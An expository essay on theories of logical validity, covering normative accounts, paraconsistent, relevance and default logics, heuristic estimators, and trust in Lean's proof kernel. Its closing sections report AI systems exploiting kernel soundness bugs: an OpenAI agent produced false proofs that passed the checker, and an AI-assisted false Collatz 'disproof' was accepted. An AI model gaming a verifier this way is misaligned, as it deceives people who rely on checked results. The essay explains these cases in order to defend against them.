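The obvious way to explain why you shouldn't believe the premises of a valid argument without believing its conclusion is to appeal to truth. Suppose that when you consider a sentence, you should believe it if it is true and not otherwise. If an argument preserves truth and you believe its premises but not its conclusion, you either believe a false premise or fail to believe a true conclusion. This explanation derives the ban from truth-preservation, which Field wanted to replace. MacFarlane (2017), in *Is Logic a Normative Discipline?*, finds a similar picture in the logician Gottlob Frege. On this view, logic consists of truths, and we get instructions from them only by adding that we should judge what is true. Similarly, we get an instruction from the biological fact that rattlesnakes are poisonous by adding that one should take care with poisonous snakes. *Bridge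 Principles and Epistemic Norms* applies this strategy more generally by working out which bridge principles follow from rules about belief that we have independent reason to accept.

Field agrees that we should obey the ban if an argument necessarily preserves truth, and that a valid argument can't have a clear case of true premises and an untrue conclusion. But he thinks the explanation can't cover every valid argument, because the argument from K to 0 = 1 is valid and we can't assert that it preserves truth.

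For the general case, Field compares validity with chance. Suppose an atom has a 0.02 chance of decaying in the next minute, and Jones is 90% sure that it will decay. Something is wrong with Jones's credence, even if Jones has misleading evidence and the atom does decay. Saying that Jones would probably lose money by betting this way repeatedly doesn't explain why chances should guide belief, because "probably" refers to chance again. Field suggests that regarding the chance as 0.02 consists largely in treating 0.02 as the right credence. Similarly, someone who calls modus ponens valid and knowingly refuses its conclusions while accepting its premises doesn't understand what "valid" means. Truth-preservation still matters, much as observed frequencies matter to claims about chance, because a claim of validity that clearly conflicts with it is wrong.

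The comparison makes it less worrying that the explanation stops at some point. It doesn't show that we should give up explaining validity in terms of truth where we can, as we can for arguments about whales or prime numbers. Field's account is more useful for the paradoxical cases and for disputes between logicians.

MacFarlane doubts that the paradoxes give an independent reason to adopt the account. Field finds it odd to use the reasoning from K to 0 = 1 while refusing to call it valid. According to MacFarlane, this is odd only if anyone who accepts the ban thereby regards the argument as valid. But Field's official position is that the ban only partly explains "valid". He declines to define validity by it because he thinks this would bring into logic unclear talk about what we should believe. MacFarlane replies that a partial explanation brings in the same talk.

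MacFarlane also gives a counterexample to the claim that the graded rule is part of the meaning of "valid". Some philosophers hold that an argument is valid if any information that supports its premises also supports its conclusion. They count "it is raining, so it must be raining" as valid, since information that establishes rain rules out dry weather. But if you are 90% sure that it is raining, you know that your information doesn't rule out dry weather, so you can have credence 0 in "it must be raining". The graded rule would require at least 0.9. These philosophers may be mistaken about validity, but they don't seem to be confused about what the word means. The example doesn't count against the original ban, because someone who is certain of rain should also accept that it must be raining. A program that adds up uncertainties in ordinary prose would need to treat "must" with care, since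 the word can express certainty as well as mark a conclusion.

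## Inference that preserves something other than truth

Some logicians want a valid argument to preserve a property other than truth, or to do more than preserve truth. Many start from a task that classical logic handles badly, such as reasoning from conflicting reports.

### Conflicting reports

Suppose two technicians enter reports in a maintenance database. One reports that the pump is broken, and the other reports that it isn't. A program that reasons classically can now derive anything, by the same steps that led from the Liar sentence to 0 = 1:

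1. The pump is broken. (First report)
2. The pump is not broken. (Second report)
3. The pump is broken or the moon is made of cheese. (From 1)
4. The moon is made of cheese. (From 2 and 3, by disjunctive syllogism)

In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, which logicians call explosion. Explosion can't lead from truth to falsehood, but a large database usually contains a contradiction somewhere, and a mistake about a pump shouldn't affect the program's conclusions about everything else.

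In 1977 the philosopher Nuel Belnap proposed a logic for a computer in this position. Each sentence can carry a "told true" mark, a "told false" mark, both marks or neither, which gives four values. The marks on a complex sentence depend on its parts:

- "Not A" carries "told true" if A carries "told false", and the other way round.
- "A or B" carries "told true" if at least one part does, and "told false" if both parts do.
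- "A and B" carries "told true" if both parts do, and "told false" if at least one does.

An argument is valid if its conclusion is marked "told true" whenever all its premises are. A valid argument therefore preserves support from the reports, whether or not the reports are true.

In the example, "the pump is broken" has both marks, and "the moon is made of cheese" has neither because nobody has reported on it. Lines 1, 2 and 3 are all marked "told true", but line 4 isn't. Disjunctive syllogism is therefore invalid, and the contradiction about the pump doesn't imply unrelated claims.

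The drawback is that the computer can't use disjunctive syllogism even when the reports are consistent. Suppose one technician reports only that the pump or the valve is broken, and another reports that the pump is fine. Any engineer would then check the valve. Belnap's computer handles the first report by keeping two records, one in which the pump is broken and one in which the valve is. After the second report, the first record marks the pump as both broken and fine, and still has nothing about the valve. The computer concludes only what every record supports, so it doesn't conclude that the valve is broken. You could have it ignore contradictory records when it has a consistent one, but then a later report might force it to withdraw a conclusion, which never happens with a valid argument in Belnap's logic.

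### Contradictions that are true

Belnap's "both" means only that the reports conflict, whereas Graham Priest believes that some contradictions are true. His logic LP is the system described earlier with the values T, U and F, and he reads U as "both true and false". When all the premises of a valid LP argument are at least true (T or U), its conclusion is too.

Priest holds that the Liar sentence L is both true and false, which gives a counterexample to disjunctive syllogism:

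- L or 0 = 1. Not L. Therefore, 0 = 1.

The first premise is true because L is true, and the second is true because L is false. The conclusion is only false.

In LP, "if A then B" means "not A, or B", so modus ponens fails for the same reason. In *Metatheory and dialetheism*, Priest (2020) concedes that one can't prove much from the axioms of set theory with this conditional. But modus ponens fails only when A is both true and false, so he adds it as a default in a logic called LPm, which lets you infer B from A and "if A then B" unless A turns out to be contradictory.

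LP's definition of validity uses the same weak conditional: if the premises are true in an interpretation, so is the conclusion. So even when you know that an argument is valid and its premises are true, you can infer only by default that its conclusion is true. Priest accepts that if this definition gives the meaning of "valid", every deductive inference ultimately rests on a default. He compares this to a promise to return a weapon, which is normally a good reason to return it, but not if the owner is planning a murder.

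Priest presents an argument, due in effect to Young, that for a certain self-referential sentence D, the inference "D, therefore D" is both valid and invalid. Priest doesn't find this very troubling, since nobody needs that inference, but he adds that no one has shown how far the inconsistency spreads.

### Relevance

Relevance logicians reject explosion for a different reason, which is that the pump has nothing to do with the moon. They also reject some arguments that contain no contradiction:

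- Snow is white. Therefore, the pump is broken or the pump is not broken.

Classical logic and LP both count this as valid because the conclusion is always true. Relevance logicians require some connection between premises and conclusion. At a minimum, the two must have a sentence letter in common. Sharing a letter isn't enough for validity, as "A, therefore A and B" shows. For arguments that use only "and", "or" and "not", the standard relevance logics agree with Belnap's four-valued logic:

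| Argument | Classical | LP | Belnap and relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B; so A | valid | valid | valid |
| A, not A; so B | valid | invalid | invalid |
| A or B, not A; so B | valid | invalid | invalid |
| A; so B or not B | valid | valid | invalid |

Relevance logic also has a stricter "if". In classical logic, you can suppose that the moon is made of cheese, repeat the known fact that snow is white, and conclude that if the moon is made of cheese, then snow is white. Alan Anderson and Belnap allowed conditional proof only when the derivation uses the supposition. In their system, every supposition has a number, and each line lists the numbers of the suppositions it depends on. A program could easily keep these lists.

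But each step of the derivation about the moon looks fine on its own. The first adds "or the moon is made of cheese" to a sentence we already have, and the second is disjunctive syllogism. In both, the premises and conclusion share a letter. To avoid the irrelevant conclusion, relevance logicians have to reject one of the steps or stop us from chaining them. Most reject disjunctive syllogism, so they have the same problem with the valve as Belnap's computer.

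As MacFarlane points out, some theorists think validity requires relevance in addition to truth-preservation. They can grant that explosion never leads from truth to falsehood and still call the argument about the moon invalid. They deny that truth-preservation is enough for validity, while Field holds that an argument can be valid without our being able to say that it preserves truth. Stephen Read, whom MacFarlane mentions as an exception, argues that relevant validity is truth-preservation. On Read's view, a valid argument can't have true premises and a false conclusion, where "and" is the stronger conjunction called fusion.

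### Conclusions that can be withdrawn

Classical validity is monotonic, which means that adding premises to a valid argument never makes it invalid. MacFarlane lists this among the things that logic students find unintuitive, since it holds even when the new premise contradicts the conclusion. Most everyday reasoning isn't monotonic:

- Tweety is a bird. Therefore, Tweety flies.

If you then learn that Tweety is a penguin, you should withdraw the conclusion, although you still accept the premise. You could try to make the argument valid by adding that all birds fly except penguins, ostriches, birds with broken wings and so on. But you would never finish the list, and you would have to check Tweety against every item before concluding anything.

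In 1990 Sarit Kraus, Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor proposed rules for this kind of inference. Here, "A normally implies B" means that someone who knows only A may conclude B for the time being.

| Rule | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Reflexivity | A normally implies A. |
| Left logical equivalence | Logically equivalent sentences normally imply the same things. |
| Right weakening | If A normally implies B, and C follows classically from B, then A normally implies C. |
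| Cut | If A normally implies B, and "A and B" normally implies C, then A normally implies C. |
| Cautious monotonicity | If A normally implies B and also normally implies C, then "A and B" normally implies C. |
| Or | If A normally implies C, and B normally implies C, then "A or B" normally implies C. |

They showed that these rules amount to truth-preservation in the most normal cases. When the possible cases are ordered by how normal they are, A normally implies B if B is true in all the most normal cases in which A is true. The relation defined by any such ordering obeys the six rules, and any relation that obeys the rules can be defined by some such ordering.

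Suppose there are just three cases, starting with the most normal:

1. Tweety is a sparrow and flies.
2. Tweety is a penguin and doesn't fly.
3. Tweety is a penguin and flies.

Tweety is a bird in all three cases and flies in the most normal one. So "Tweety is a bird" normally implies "Tweety flies". If we add that Tweety is a penguin, the second case is the most normal one left, and the conclusion no longer follows.

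Cautious monotonicity is the limited form of monotonicity that remains in reasoning about what is normally true. A premise can be added without losing a conclusion if both already follow from the original premises. For example, birds normally have feathers and normally fly, so feathered birds normally fly. The conclusion still holds after adding the premise that the birds have feathers because all the most normal birds already have them.

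Ordinary chaining also fails, since penguins are birds and birds normally fly, but penguins don't normally fly. The cut rule avoids this because its second step must start from "A and B" rather than B alone. A program that checks a chain of such inferences therefore has to test each step against everything established so far, while a classical checker needs to look only at the lines the step cites. Textual entailment, the task of judging whether one passage supports another, often involves inferences of this kind.

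The six rules are weak. They don't let us infer from "birds normally fly" that birds hatched on a Tuesday normally fly, because they allow an ordering in which those birds are unusual and flightless. Lehmann and Magidor later studied a further rule, which lets us add any information that the premises don't normally rule out. This rule permits the inference about Tuesday birds, but we still have to decide what is normal.

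"Normally" also can't mean "with high probability". Under the rules, if A normally implies B and normally implies C, then it normally implies "B and C". Each ticket in a large lottery very probably loses, so it would follow that normally all of them lose. So a program can't find its defaults by accepting everything above some probability.

### Estimates without proof

Mathematicians often estimate a quantity with some confidence when they can prove little about it. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) aims to make this kind of reasoning as precise as proof. A proof checker gives no verdict on a statement if the purported proof fails. The paper's proposed heuristic estimator takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and always returns a best guess. If it has probabilities for two events and no argument that connects them, it treats the events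 as independent and multiplies their probabilities to estimate the chance that both occur. A later argument can reveal a connection and change the estimate.

One of their examples is the number of twin primes, which are pairs of primes x and x + 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N = 10¹⁸ is prime with probability about 1/ln N, or about 1 in 41. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability about 1 in 1,718, giving about 582 trillion pairs.

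But the two events aren't independent, as we can see by looking at divisibility by small primes:

- Independence would make x and x + 2 both odd a quarter of the time. In fact they are both odd half the time, so we multiply the estimate by 2.
- Independence would give a chance of 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 that 3 divides neither number. The real chance is 1/3, so we multiply by 3/4.
- For 5 the factor is 15/16, and the factors for larger primes are closer and closer to 1.

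Together these corrections raise the estimate by about 32%, to 769 trillion. The actual number is about 809 trillion. Most of the remaining gap comes from using 1/ln N for all the numbers up to N, since primes are more common among the smaller ones.

For pairs of primes x and x + 1, the estimate that assumes independence is again 582 trillion. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so the first correction multiplies the estimate by 0, and the only such pair is 2 and 3. Before this correction, the same reasoning assigns probability 1 to there being infinitely many such pairs. Christiano and colleagues explain that these probabilities allow for chance but not for the possibility that someone will notice a new connection.

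The connection can be much harder to spot. Similar reasoning wrongly predicts that a³ + b³ = c³ almost certainly has a solution in positive whole numbers. The equation has none, because any large solution would have to come from a smaller one.

A correct argument can also make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, and we know nothing else about them. The best estimate of A + B + C is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises it to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has moved the estimate away from the truth. Someone who chooses which arguments to present can do this deliberately. In classical proof, by contrast, no selection of valid arguments can lead from true premises to a false conclusion.

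Christiano and colleagues wanted an estimator to respect proofs, so that if an argument proves that a quantity is at least 0, the estimate is too. They also wanted the estimate of a sum to equal the sum of the estimates. They knew of no estimator with all the properties they wanted, and their best attempt often gave probabilities below 0 or above 1.

One attraction is that an estimator might be able to rely on its own reasoning. Löb's theorem says, roughly, that a proof system can prove "if A is provable in this system, then A" only when it can already prove A. An estimator could instead treat the existence of a persuasive argument for A as evidence for A, even without having the argument. It wouldn't have to give high probability to "if there is a persuasive argument for A, then A", since a better argument might point the other way. Christiano and colleagues therefore write that Löb's theorem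 and similar obstacles "don't seem to apply". They suggest that such an estimator could use the standard axioms of set theory, ZFC, to conclude that ZFC is almost certainly consistent, although ZFC can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. But nobody has such an algorithm yet, and they admit that the idea can't really be investigated without a clearer picture of how the estimator would work.

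### Work on estimators since 2022

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. For example, an estimator might be used to estimate the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no further information, its expected value for each digit is 4.5, so its estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and proofs of all twenty digits bring it to the correct value, 78. Before seeing the first proof, the estimator should expect its next estimate to be 90 on average, since otherwise it should already have changed its estimate.

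This principle is hard to meet. In one simple setting, they tried to find estimates whose errors would be uncorrelated with a few simple predictors. They showed that computing such estimates with a linear formula is at least as hard as a class of counting problems that computer scientists think no efficient program can solve.

In 2025 the researchers' organisation, the Alignment Research Center, switched to a more concrete goal, which its *ARC progress update* describes as estimating a neural network's behaviour more accurately than is possible by running the network on random inputs. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, achieved this for simple networks with random weights. Their method starts from the input distribution and approximates the averages, correlations and some more complex relationships for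 each layer in turn. They proved that, for a network with n units in each layer and a fixed number of layers, the method can match the accuracy of sampling about n times faster if the required accuracy is high enough. In tests on networks with 256 units per layer, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling did.

This is progress, but it isn't yet a general standard for arguments. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that relationships the method doesn't track can become important during training. For a trained network, the method would probably need extra advice about which relationships to track, and the researchers are still working out how to produce it.

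The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also lacks a precise account of which arguments should count. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC wants "mechanistic" estimates but has no clear definition of the word. The rough idea is never to assume that cases you haven't examined resemble those you have. Suppose you want to estimate the fraction of numbers up to 2³⁰ that have an even number of prime factors. You check 1,000 of them and find that 600 do. Sampling gives an estimate of 60%. A mechanistic estimator that starts by giving each number a 50% chance changes the probabilities of only the 1,000 numbers it has checked, so its estimate barely moves from 50%.

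If an estimate of this kind turns out badly wrong, the researchers expect there to be a reason that someone could state as a further argument. This is plausible, and it fits the failures with neighbouring primes and cubes. But someone who has the estimate today can't use this to tell whether such an argument is still missing.

### Rival accounts or different tasks?

In *What is Logical Validity?*, Field says a disagreement "seems merely verbal" if one side rejects a classical argument only because it wants arguments to do more than preserve truth. Some relevance logicians, for example, also want arguments to stay relevant to a conversation, and users of linear logic may want them to keep track of resources. Some supporters of intuitionistic logic, which doesn't accept "A or not A" in general, think classical reasoning leads to error, while others just want proofs that give more information.

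On this view, Belnap's logic needn't compete with classical logic. An engineer can use it to find out what the reports support and then reason classically about which report to believe. Similarly, no one who infers that Tweety flies thinks the conclusion is guaranteed. Heuristic estimators are meant to agree with proofs where they exist and to give estimates elsewhere.

Priest's disagreement with classical logicians over disjunctive syllogism is different, because both sides care about truth. It also passes Field's test for a genuine disagreement, which is whether the two sides place different constraints on belief. MacFarlane objects that this test works only if those constraints are all there is to validity. If they are only part of it, people could accept the same constraints and still disagree about what is valid. For example, a relevance logician and a classical logician may both think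 you should never believe a contradiction. Neither would tell you to believe that the moon is made of cheese because you have conflicting reports about a pump. They may give the same advice in every such case, yet the relevance logician can insist that the classical logician is wrong about what follows from what. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, MacFarlane himself hoped that thinking about how logic should guide reasoning would help settle the dispute over relevance.

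A program can apply several of these standards to the same document, but it must record which standard each step met. If a classical proof uses "Tweety flies" as a premise, every later line that depends on it may also have to be withdrawn, even if each classical step is valid.

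## Validity as acceptance by a proof checker

A proof checker doesn't search for cases with true premises and a false conclusion. It tests whether each step follows one of a fixed set of rules. There is an account of validity to match, on which an argument is valid if permitted rules lead from its premises to its conclusion. Murzi and Carrara quote Stewart Shapiro's version, which requires a chain of "legitimate, gap-free (self-evident) rules of inference". A step is gap-free if you can't break it into smaller ones. Here is the argument about whales in steps of roughly that size:

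1. All whales are mammals. (Premise)
2. All mammals breathe air. (Premise)
3. w is a whale. (Supposition)
4. w is a mammal. (From 1 and 3)
5. w breathes air. (From 2 and 4)
6. All whales breathe air. (From 3 to 5, because w could be any whale)

One attraction of this account is that it explains how we can find out that an argument is valid. Priest objected that if validity is a generalisation about every case, we would have to know that our own argument preserves truth before we could know that it is valid, so we could never learn anything from its validity. Murzi and Carrara reply that we don't usually learn a generalisation by checking its instances. The problem doesn't arise on the rule-based account, because anyone can check a six-line proof against the rules.

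It is unclear what makes a rule "legitimate" on this account. Different sets of rules can yield the same valid arguments, so it seems arbitrary to define validity by one of them. And if a legitimate rule is just one that preserves truth, the account reduces to the usual definition. Some philosophers hoped to avoid this problem by saying that the rules for a word like "and" give the word its meaning, and so need no further justification.

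### Prior's "tonk"

In 1960 the philosopher Arthur Prior attacked this idea by inventing a connective, "tonk", with two rules:

- From A, infer "A tonk B".
- From "A tonk B", infer B.

The rule for introducing "tonk" resembles the one for "or", and the rule for eliminating it resembles the one for "and". Together they prove anything:

1. Whales are mammals. (Premise)
2. Whales are mammals tonk 0 = 1. (From 1)
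3. 0 = 1. (From 2)

If rules could make themselves legitimate by giving a word its meaning, this argument would be valid.

Anyone who defines validity by truth can easily reject "tonk", because no meaning for it makes both of its rules preserve truth. Suppose A is true and B is false. The introduction rule then preserves truth only if "A tonk B" is true, but the elimination rule preserves it only if "A tonk B" is false.

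Belnap, who later devised the four-valued logic for conflicting reports, gave a reply in 1962 that doesn't mention truth. New rules are acceptable only if they prove nothing new in the old vocabulary. Adding "and" to a language lets you derive new sentences that contain "and", but no others. Adding "tonk" lets you derive 0 = 1 from a fact about whales. (The derivation chains the two rules together, so a logic that restricts chaining, like Ripley's, can tolerate "tonk".)

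Belnap's test depends on which rules you start with. Take a language whose only logical word is "if", with modus ponens and conditional proof as its rules. They don't prove this sentence, known as Peirce's law:

If (if (if A then B), then A), then A.

Peirce's law becomes provable once we add the classical rules for "not", although the law doesn't contain "not". So classical negation fails the test. It would have passed if Peirce's law had been among the original rules. It seems odd that whether "not" is acceptable depends on what we had already assumed about "if".

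### Matching rules

Michael Dummett and Dag Prawitz looked instead at how the rules for a word fit together. They developed Gerhard Gentzen's suggestion from the 1930s that the introduction rules define a word and the elimination rules draw consequences from that definition. Dummett called a good fit between the two kinds of rules "harmony".

The rules for "and" are in harmony. Suppose a proof derives A, derives B, combines them into "A and B", and then infers A. The last two steps are a detour, and you can delete them because the proof already contains a derivation of A. You can't do this with "tonk", because a proof that goes from A to "A tonk B" and then to B need not contain any other derivation of B.

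Prawitz turned the removal of detours into a definition of validity:

- A direct proof ends with an introduction rule, and the proofs it builds on are valid. A direct proof of "A and B", for example, consists of a valid proof of A and a valid proof of B.
- Any other proof without premises is valid if removing its detours turns it into a direct proof.
- An argument with premises is valid if supplying valid proofs of its premises always produces a valid proof of its conclusion.

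The clause about premises has the same shape as truth-preservation, with "has a valid proof" in place of "is true".

This replacement changes which arguments are valid. A direct proof of "A or not A" must contain a proof of A or a proof of "not A", and for many sentences we have neither. Dummett and Prawitz therefore didn't accept "A or not A", the law of excluded middle, as a general law. Defenders of classical logic can reply that their rules are also in harmony if arguments may have several conclusions, as Restall allows, so harmony alone doesn't settle the dispute.

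Harmony between a word's rules also isn't enough to prevent paradox. The rules that take us from A to "A is true" and back are in harmony, but Curry's proof uses them to derive 0 = 1. The proof takes a detour when it establishes "if K is true, then 0 = 1" by conditional proof and then immediately uses that conditional in modus ponens. To remove the detour, we replace the supposition that K is true with the proof of "K is true". The new proof has another detour, from K to "K is true" and straight back, and removing it gives the original proof again. Prawitz observed this kind of loop in 1965, in a paradox about sets. Since the proof never becomes direct, it isn't valid by Prawitz's definition, even though every rule in it seems acceptable.

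Proof assistants such as Lean build a version of harmony into their definitions. To define a new connective in Lean, you normally list its introduction rules, and the kernel generates the elimination rule. If you define "tonk" by the rule that leads from A to "A tonk B", the generated rule lets you infer from "A tonk B" only what follows from A. The kernel also rejects definitions with the structure of a Curry sentence. For example, you can't define a proposition K whose introduction rule requires a proof of "if K, then 0 = 1", because K may not appear in the "if" part of a premise in its own introduction rule.

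### From source text to the kernel

Mathematicians turned to proof assistants partly because human referees couldn't always be sure a proof was correct. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* describes the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, that Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced in 1998. After four years, a panel of twelve referees was only "99% sure" of it. In 2003, Hales began a project to check the proof by computer, which was completed in 2014.

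A much smaller theorem is enough to show what such a check involves. This one, adapted from *Lean (proof assistant)*, states that if A and B, then B and A:

```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A := by
  intro h
  apply And.intro
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The opening line introduces two propositions and states the theorem, with ∧ for "and" and → for "if ... then". The other lines are tactics, which are instructions for building a proof:

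1. `intro h` supposes that A ∧ B and gives the supposition the name h. It remains to prove B ∧ A.
2. `apply And.intro` uses the introduction rule for "and", which leaves two goals, B and A.
3. `exact h.right` proves B by taking the right-hand part of h.
4. `exact h.left` proves A by taking the left-hand part.

A large program called the elaborator runs these instructions and fills in whatever the author left out. Its output is a proof term, which looks roughly like this:

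```
fun (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) => And.intro h.right h.left
```

In Lean's theory, propositions are types and their proofs are objects of those types. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The proof term for `swap` is a function that takes a proof h of A ∧ B and returns a proof of B ∧ A.

The kernel computes what the term proves. By assumption, `h` proves A ∧ B, so `h.right` proves B and `h.left` proves A. `And.intro` turns a proof of X and a proof of Y into a proof of X ∧ Y, so here it gives a proof of B ∧ A. The whole function therefore proves A ∧ B → B ∧ A, which is the stated theorem, so the kernel accepts the term.

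If you swap `h.left` and `h.right`, the term proves A ∧ B → A ∧ B. This is true but isn't the stated theorem, so Lean rejects the proof.

You could replace all four tactics with `grind`, which searches for a proof automatically. The kernel checks the term in the same way however it was found. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), a paper about a large verification project in Lean, explains that users therefore don't have to trust the automation, since the kernel will reject an invalid proof it produces. Carneiro (2024) adds that the elaborator has its own type checker, and describes the kernel as a backup in case the much larger elaborator has a bug.

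Some other proof assistants don't store proof terms. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* explains that in these systems, a program can obtain a theorem only by calling one of a few trusted functions, each of which applies a rule. Storing the term lets a separate program check it later, but a mistake in the trusted part is dangerous in both designs.

### Four things that have to be right

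When the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem may still be false or may not be the one that people wanted. Four things have to be right:

| What has to hold | How it could fail | How people check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rules are sound. | They allow a proof of 0 = 1. | Mathematicians study the rules. |
| The kernel implements the rules. | A bug makes it accept a step that the rules forbid. | Other kernels check the same proof. |
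| The formal statement says what people meant. | A theorem called "RiemannHypothesis" states something easier. | Experts read the statement and its definitions. |
| The proof uses no extra axioms. | Someone adds the rules for "tonk" as axioms. | A command lists the axioms. |

The evidence that Lean's rules are sound comes from set theory. Lean's theory is slightly stronger than the standard axioms of set theory, and mathematicians have shown that it is consistent if those axioms stay consistent when certain very large infinite sets are also assumed to exist. Few mathematicians doubt that condition, but it is an assumption, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no one can use Lean's rules to prove that they are consistent unless they are in fact inconsistent.

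Extra axioms are the easiest problem to detect. Lean lets users declare any axiom, including false ones, and lets them fill a gap in a proof with the placeholder `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` lists every assumption a theorem ultimately depends on. The theorem `swap` depends on no axioms, but most serious mathematics in Lean depends on three standard ones. One treats equivalent propositions as equal, and another makes related objects equal when you group them into classes. The third is a form of the axiom of choice, and Lean's library uses it to derive excluded middle, which the basic rules don't provide.

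No command can check whether a statement matches what you meant. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that someone can easily write a complicated statement, call it `TheRiemannHypothesis`, and prove it although it isn't the Riemann hypothesis. They could also redefine the whole numbers and prove a statement that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem.

A question can also allow an uninformative answer. Suppose you ask for a proposition P and a proof that the Riemann hypothesis holds if and only if P does, hoping that P will be "true" or "false". A solver can choose the Riemann hypothesis itself as P, which makes the proof trivial, as noted on Reservoir, Lean's index of software packages. The proof is valid and uses only standard axioms, but it doesn't show whether the Riemann hypothesis is true.

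How much checking a proof needs depends on where it came from. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may be written to exploit bugs or mislead the user. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. This is a sensible precaution even if the AI system isn't trying to deceive anyone, because a system that searches hard for anything the checker will accept may find a bug in the checker before a valid proof.

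The tick marks in the editor are usually enough to check an honest proof, though they can appear even when an imported lemma contains a `sorry`. For a malicious proof, the guide recommends a tool called comparator. The user writes the theorem's statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, exports the result as plain data, runs the kernel on that data, and checks that the proof establishes the user's statement from permitted axioms. It can't detect that the user wrote the wrong statement, and it relies on the kernel being correct.

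### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that you always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve the number when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel by Chris Bailey.

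The proof was wrong, as Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained in an August postmortem that skybrian quotes in part in the forum post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The official kernel omitted a check on one part of certain definitions. Nanoda made that check but had an unrelated bug, and the proof relied on both bugs. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a short proof of "False", Lean's name for a proposition with no proof, and the developers produced a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

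A kernel with such a bug is as bad as one that accepts "tonk", since everything follows from False. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) warned that the bug could make the kernel accept any theorem. The same trick would have "proved" either the Collatz conjecture or its negation, so the episode has no bearing on whether the conjecture is true.

The bug was in the kernel's code, and Lean's rules never permitted the proof. An honest author was unlikely to run into it, because the elaborator, which processes ordinary source text, makes the check that the kernel lacked. But comparator did not protect against the bug when it used only the official kernel.

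People don't use "valid" to mean simply "accepted by the kernel". If they did, the disproof would have been valid on July 25 and invalid a few days later, after an update. De Moura wrote in his postmortem that it was not a valid proof, because Lean's rules don't allow it. So even people who rely on the kernel every day treat its verdict as evidence of whether a proof follows the rules. If someone derived False by following Lean's rules correctly, mathematicians would presumably change the rules rather than conclude that 0 = 1. This suggests that the rules are themselves judged by another standard, and truth-preservation is the obvious candidate.

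The Collatz case was one of several that summer. Less than a week earlier, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) had announced a fix for another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found using the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparator wasn't vulnerable to that bug. *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026) lists several more fixes. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found one of the bugs with the company's internal models and reported it, and an OpenAI agent then produced two different false proofs that exploited it.

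Like Lean, Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* acknowledges in discussing the Collatz case. AI systems can now search for such bugs. This helps developers find and fix them sooner, but it also makes an old kernel version less trustworthy as models improve, even though its code stays the same.

### More than one kernel

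A second, independent kernel is useful if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each kernel has a 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting a particular false proof. If their failures are independent, the chance that both accept it is 1 in a million. If they share the bug that would let it through, the chance is still 1 in 1,000. If someone has designed the proof to pass both, as in the Collatz case, neither figure is a reliable estimate.

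The bugs of 2026 show how much independence matters. In July, the checker lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for handling the relevant definitions was translated from the official code. Nanoda handled them differently, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the Collatz proof. In August, Nanoda accepted a false proof because of another bug, which Lean's developers believe lean4lean doesn't have. Nanoda caught both of the OpenAI agent's false proofs, however. It was also unaffected by a memory error in the software that runs the official kernel, because it doesn't use that software. No single pair of kernels would have been the best choice all summer, which is a reason to use several.

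Comparator can now run nanoda alongside the official kernel, but this option is off in the sample settings on Reservoir. Users also have to keep both programs up to date, because the old version of nanoda did not protect against the Collatz proof.

The Lean Kernel Arena compares proof checkers by running them on the same proofs. In late November 2026 it had 36 entries, some of them variants of the same program, written in languages that included Rust, Haskell, COBOL and the typesetting language TeX. The Arena gave them 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Nine entries accepted at least one invalid proof. The other 27 accepted none, although some declined to judge a few of the tests. The official kernel got all 247 right, but it may still have bugs, because tests drawn from known bugs can miss those that nobody has thought of.

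Another approach is to prove that a checker is correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes lean4lean, a checker for Lean written in Lean, which makes it possible to prove theorems about the checker's code. Carneiro reports a correctness proof for parts of the kernel, and the work exposed a soundness bug. But lean4lean still had the Collatz bug, which shows that a partial proof of correctness does not protect against mistakes in the rest of the code.

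### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

Although nobody could read all 17 million lines of Alpöge's proof, mathematicians could read the statement it proves. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), two independent comparison tools confirmed that this statement is identical to the one already called `RiemannHypothesis` in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library.

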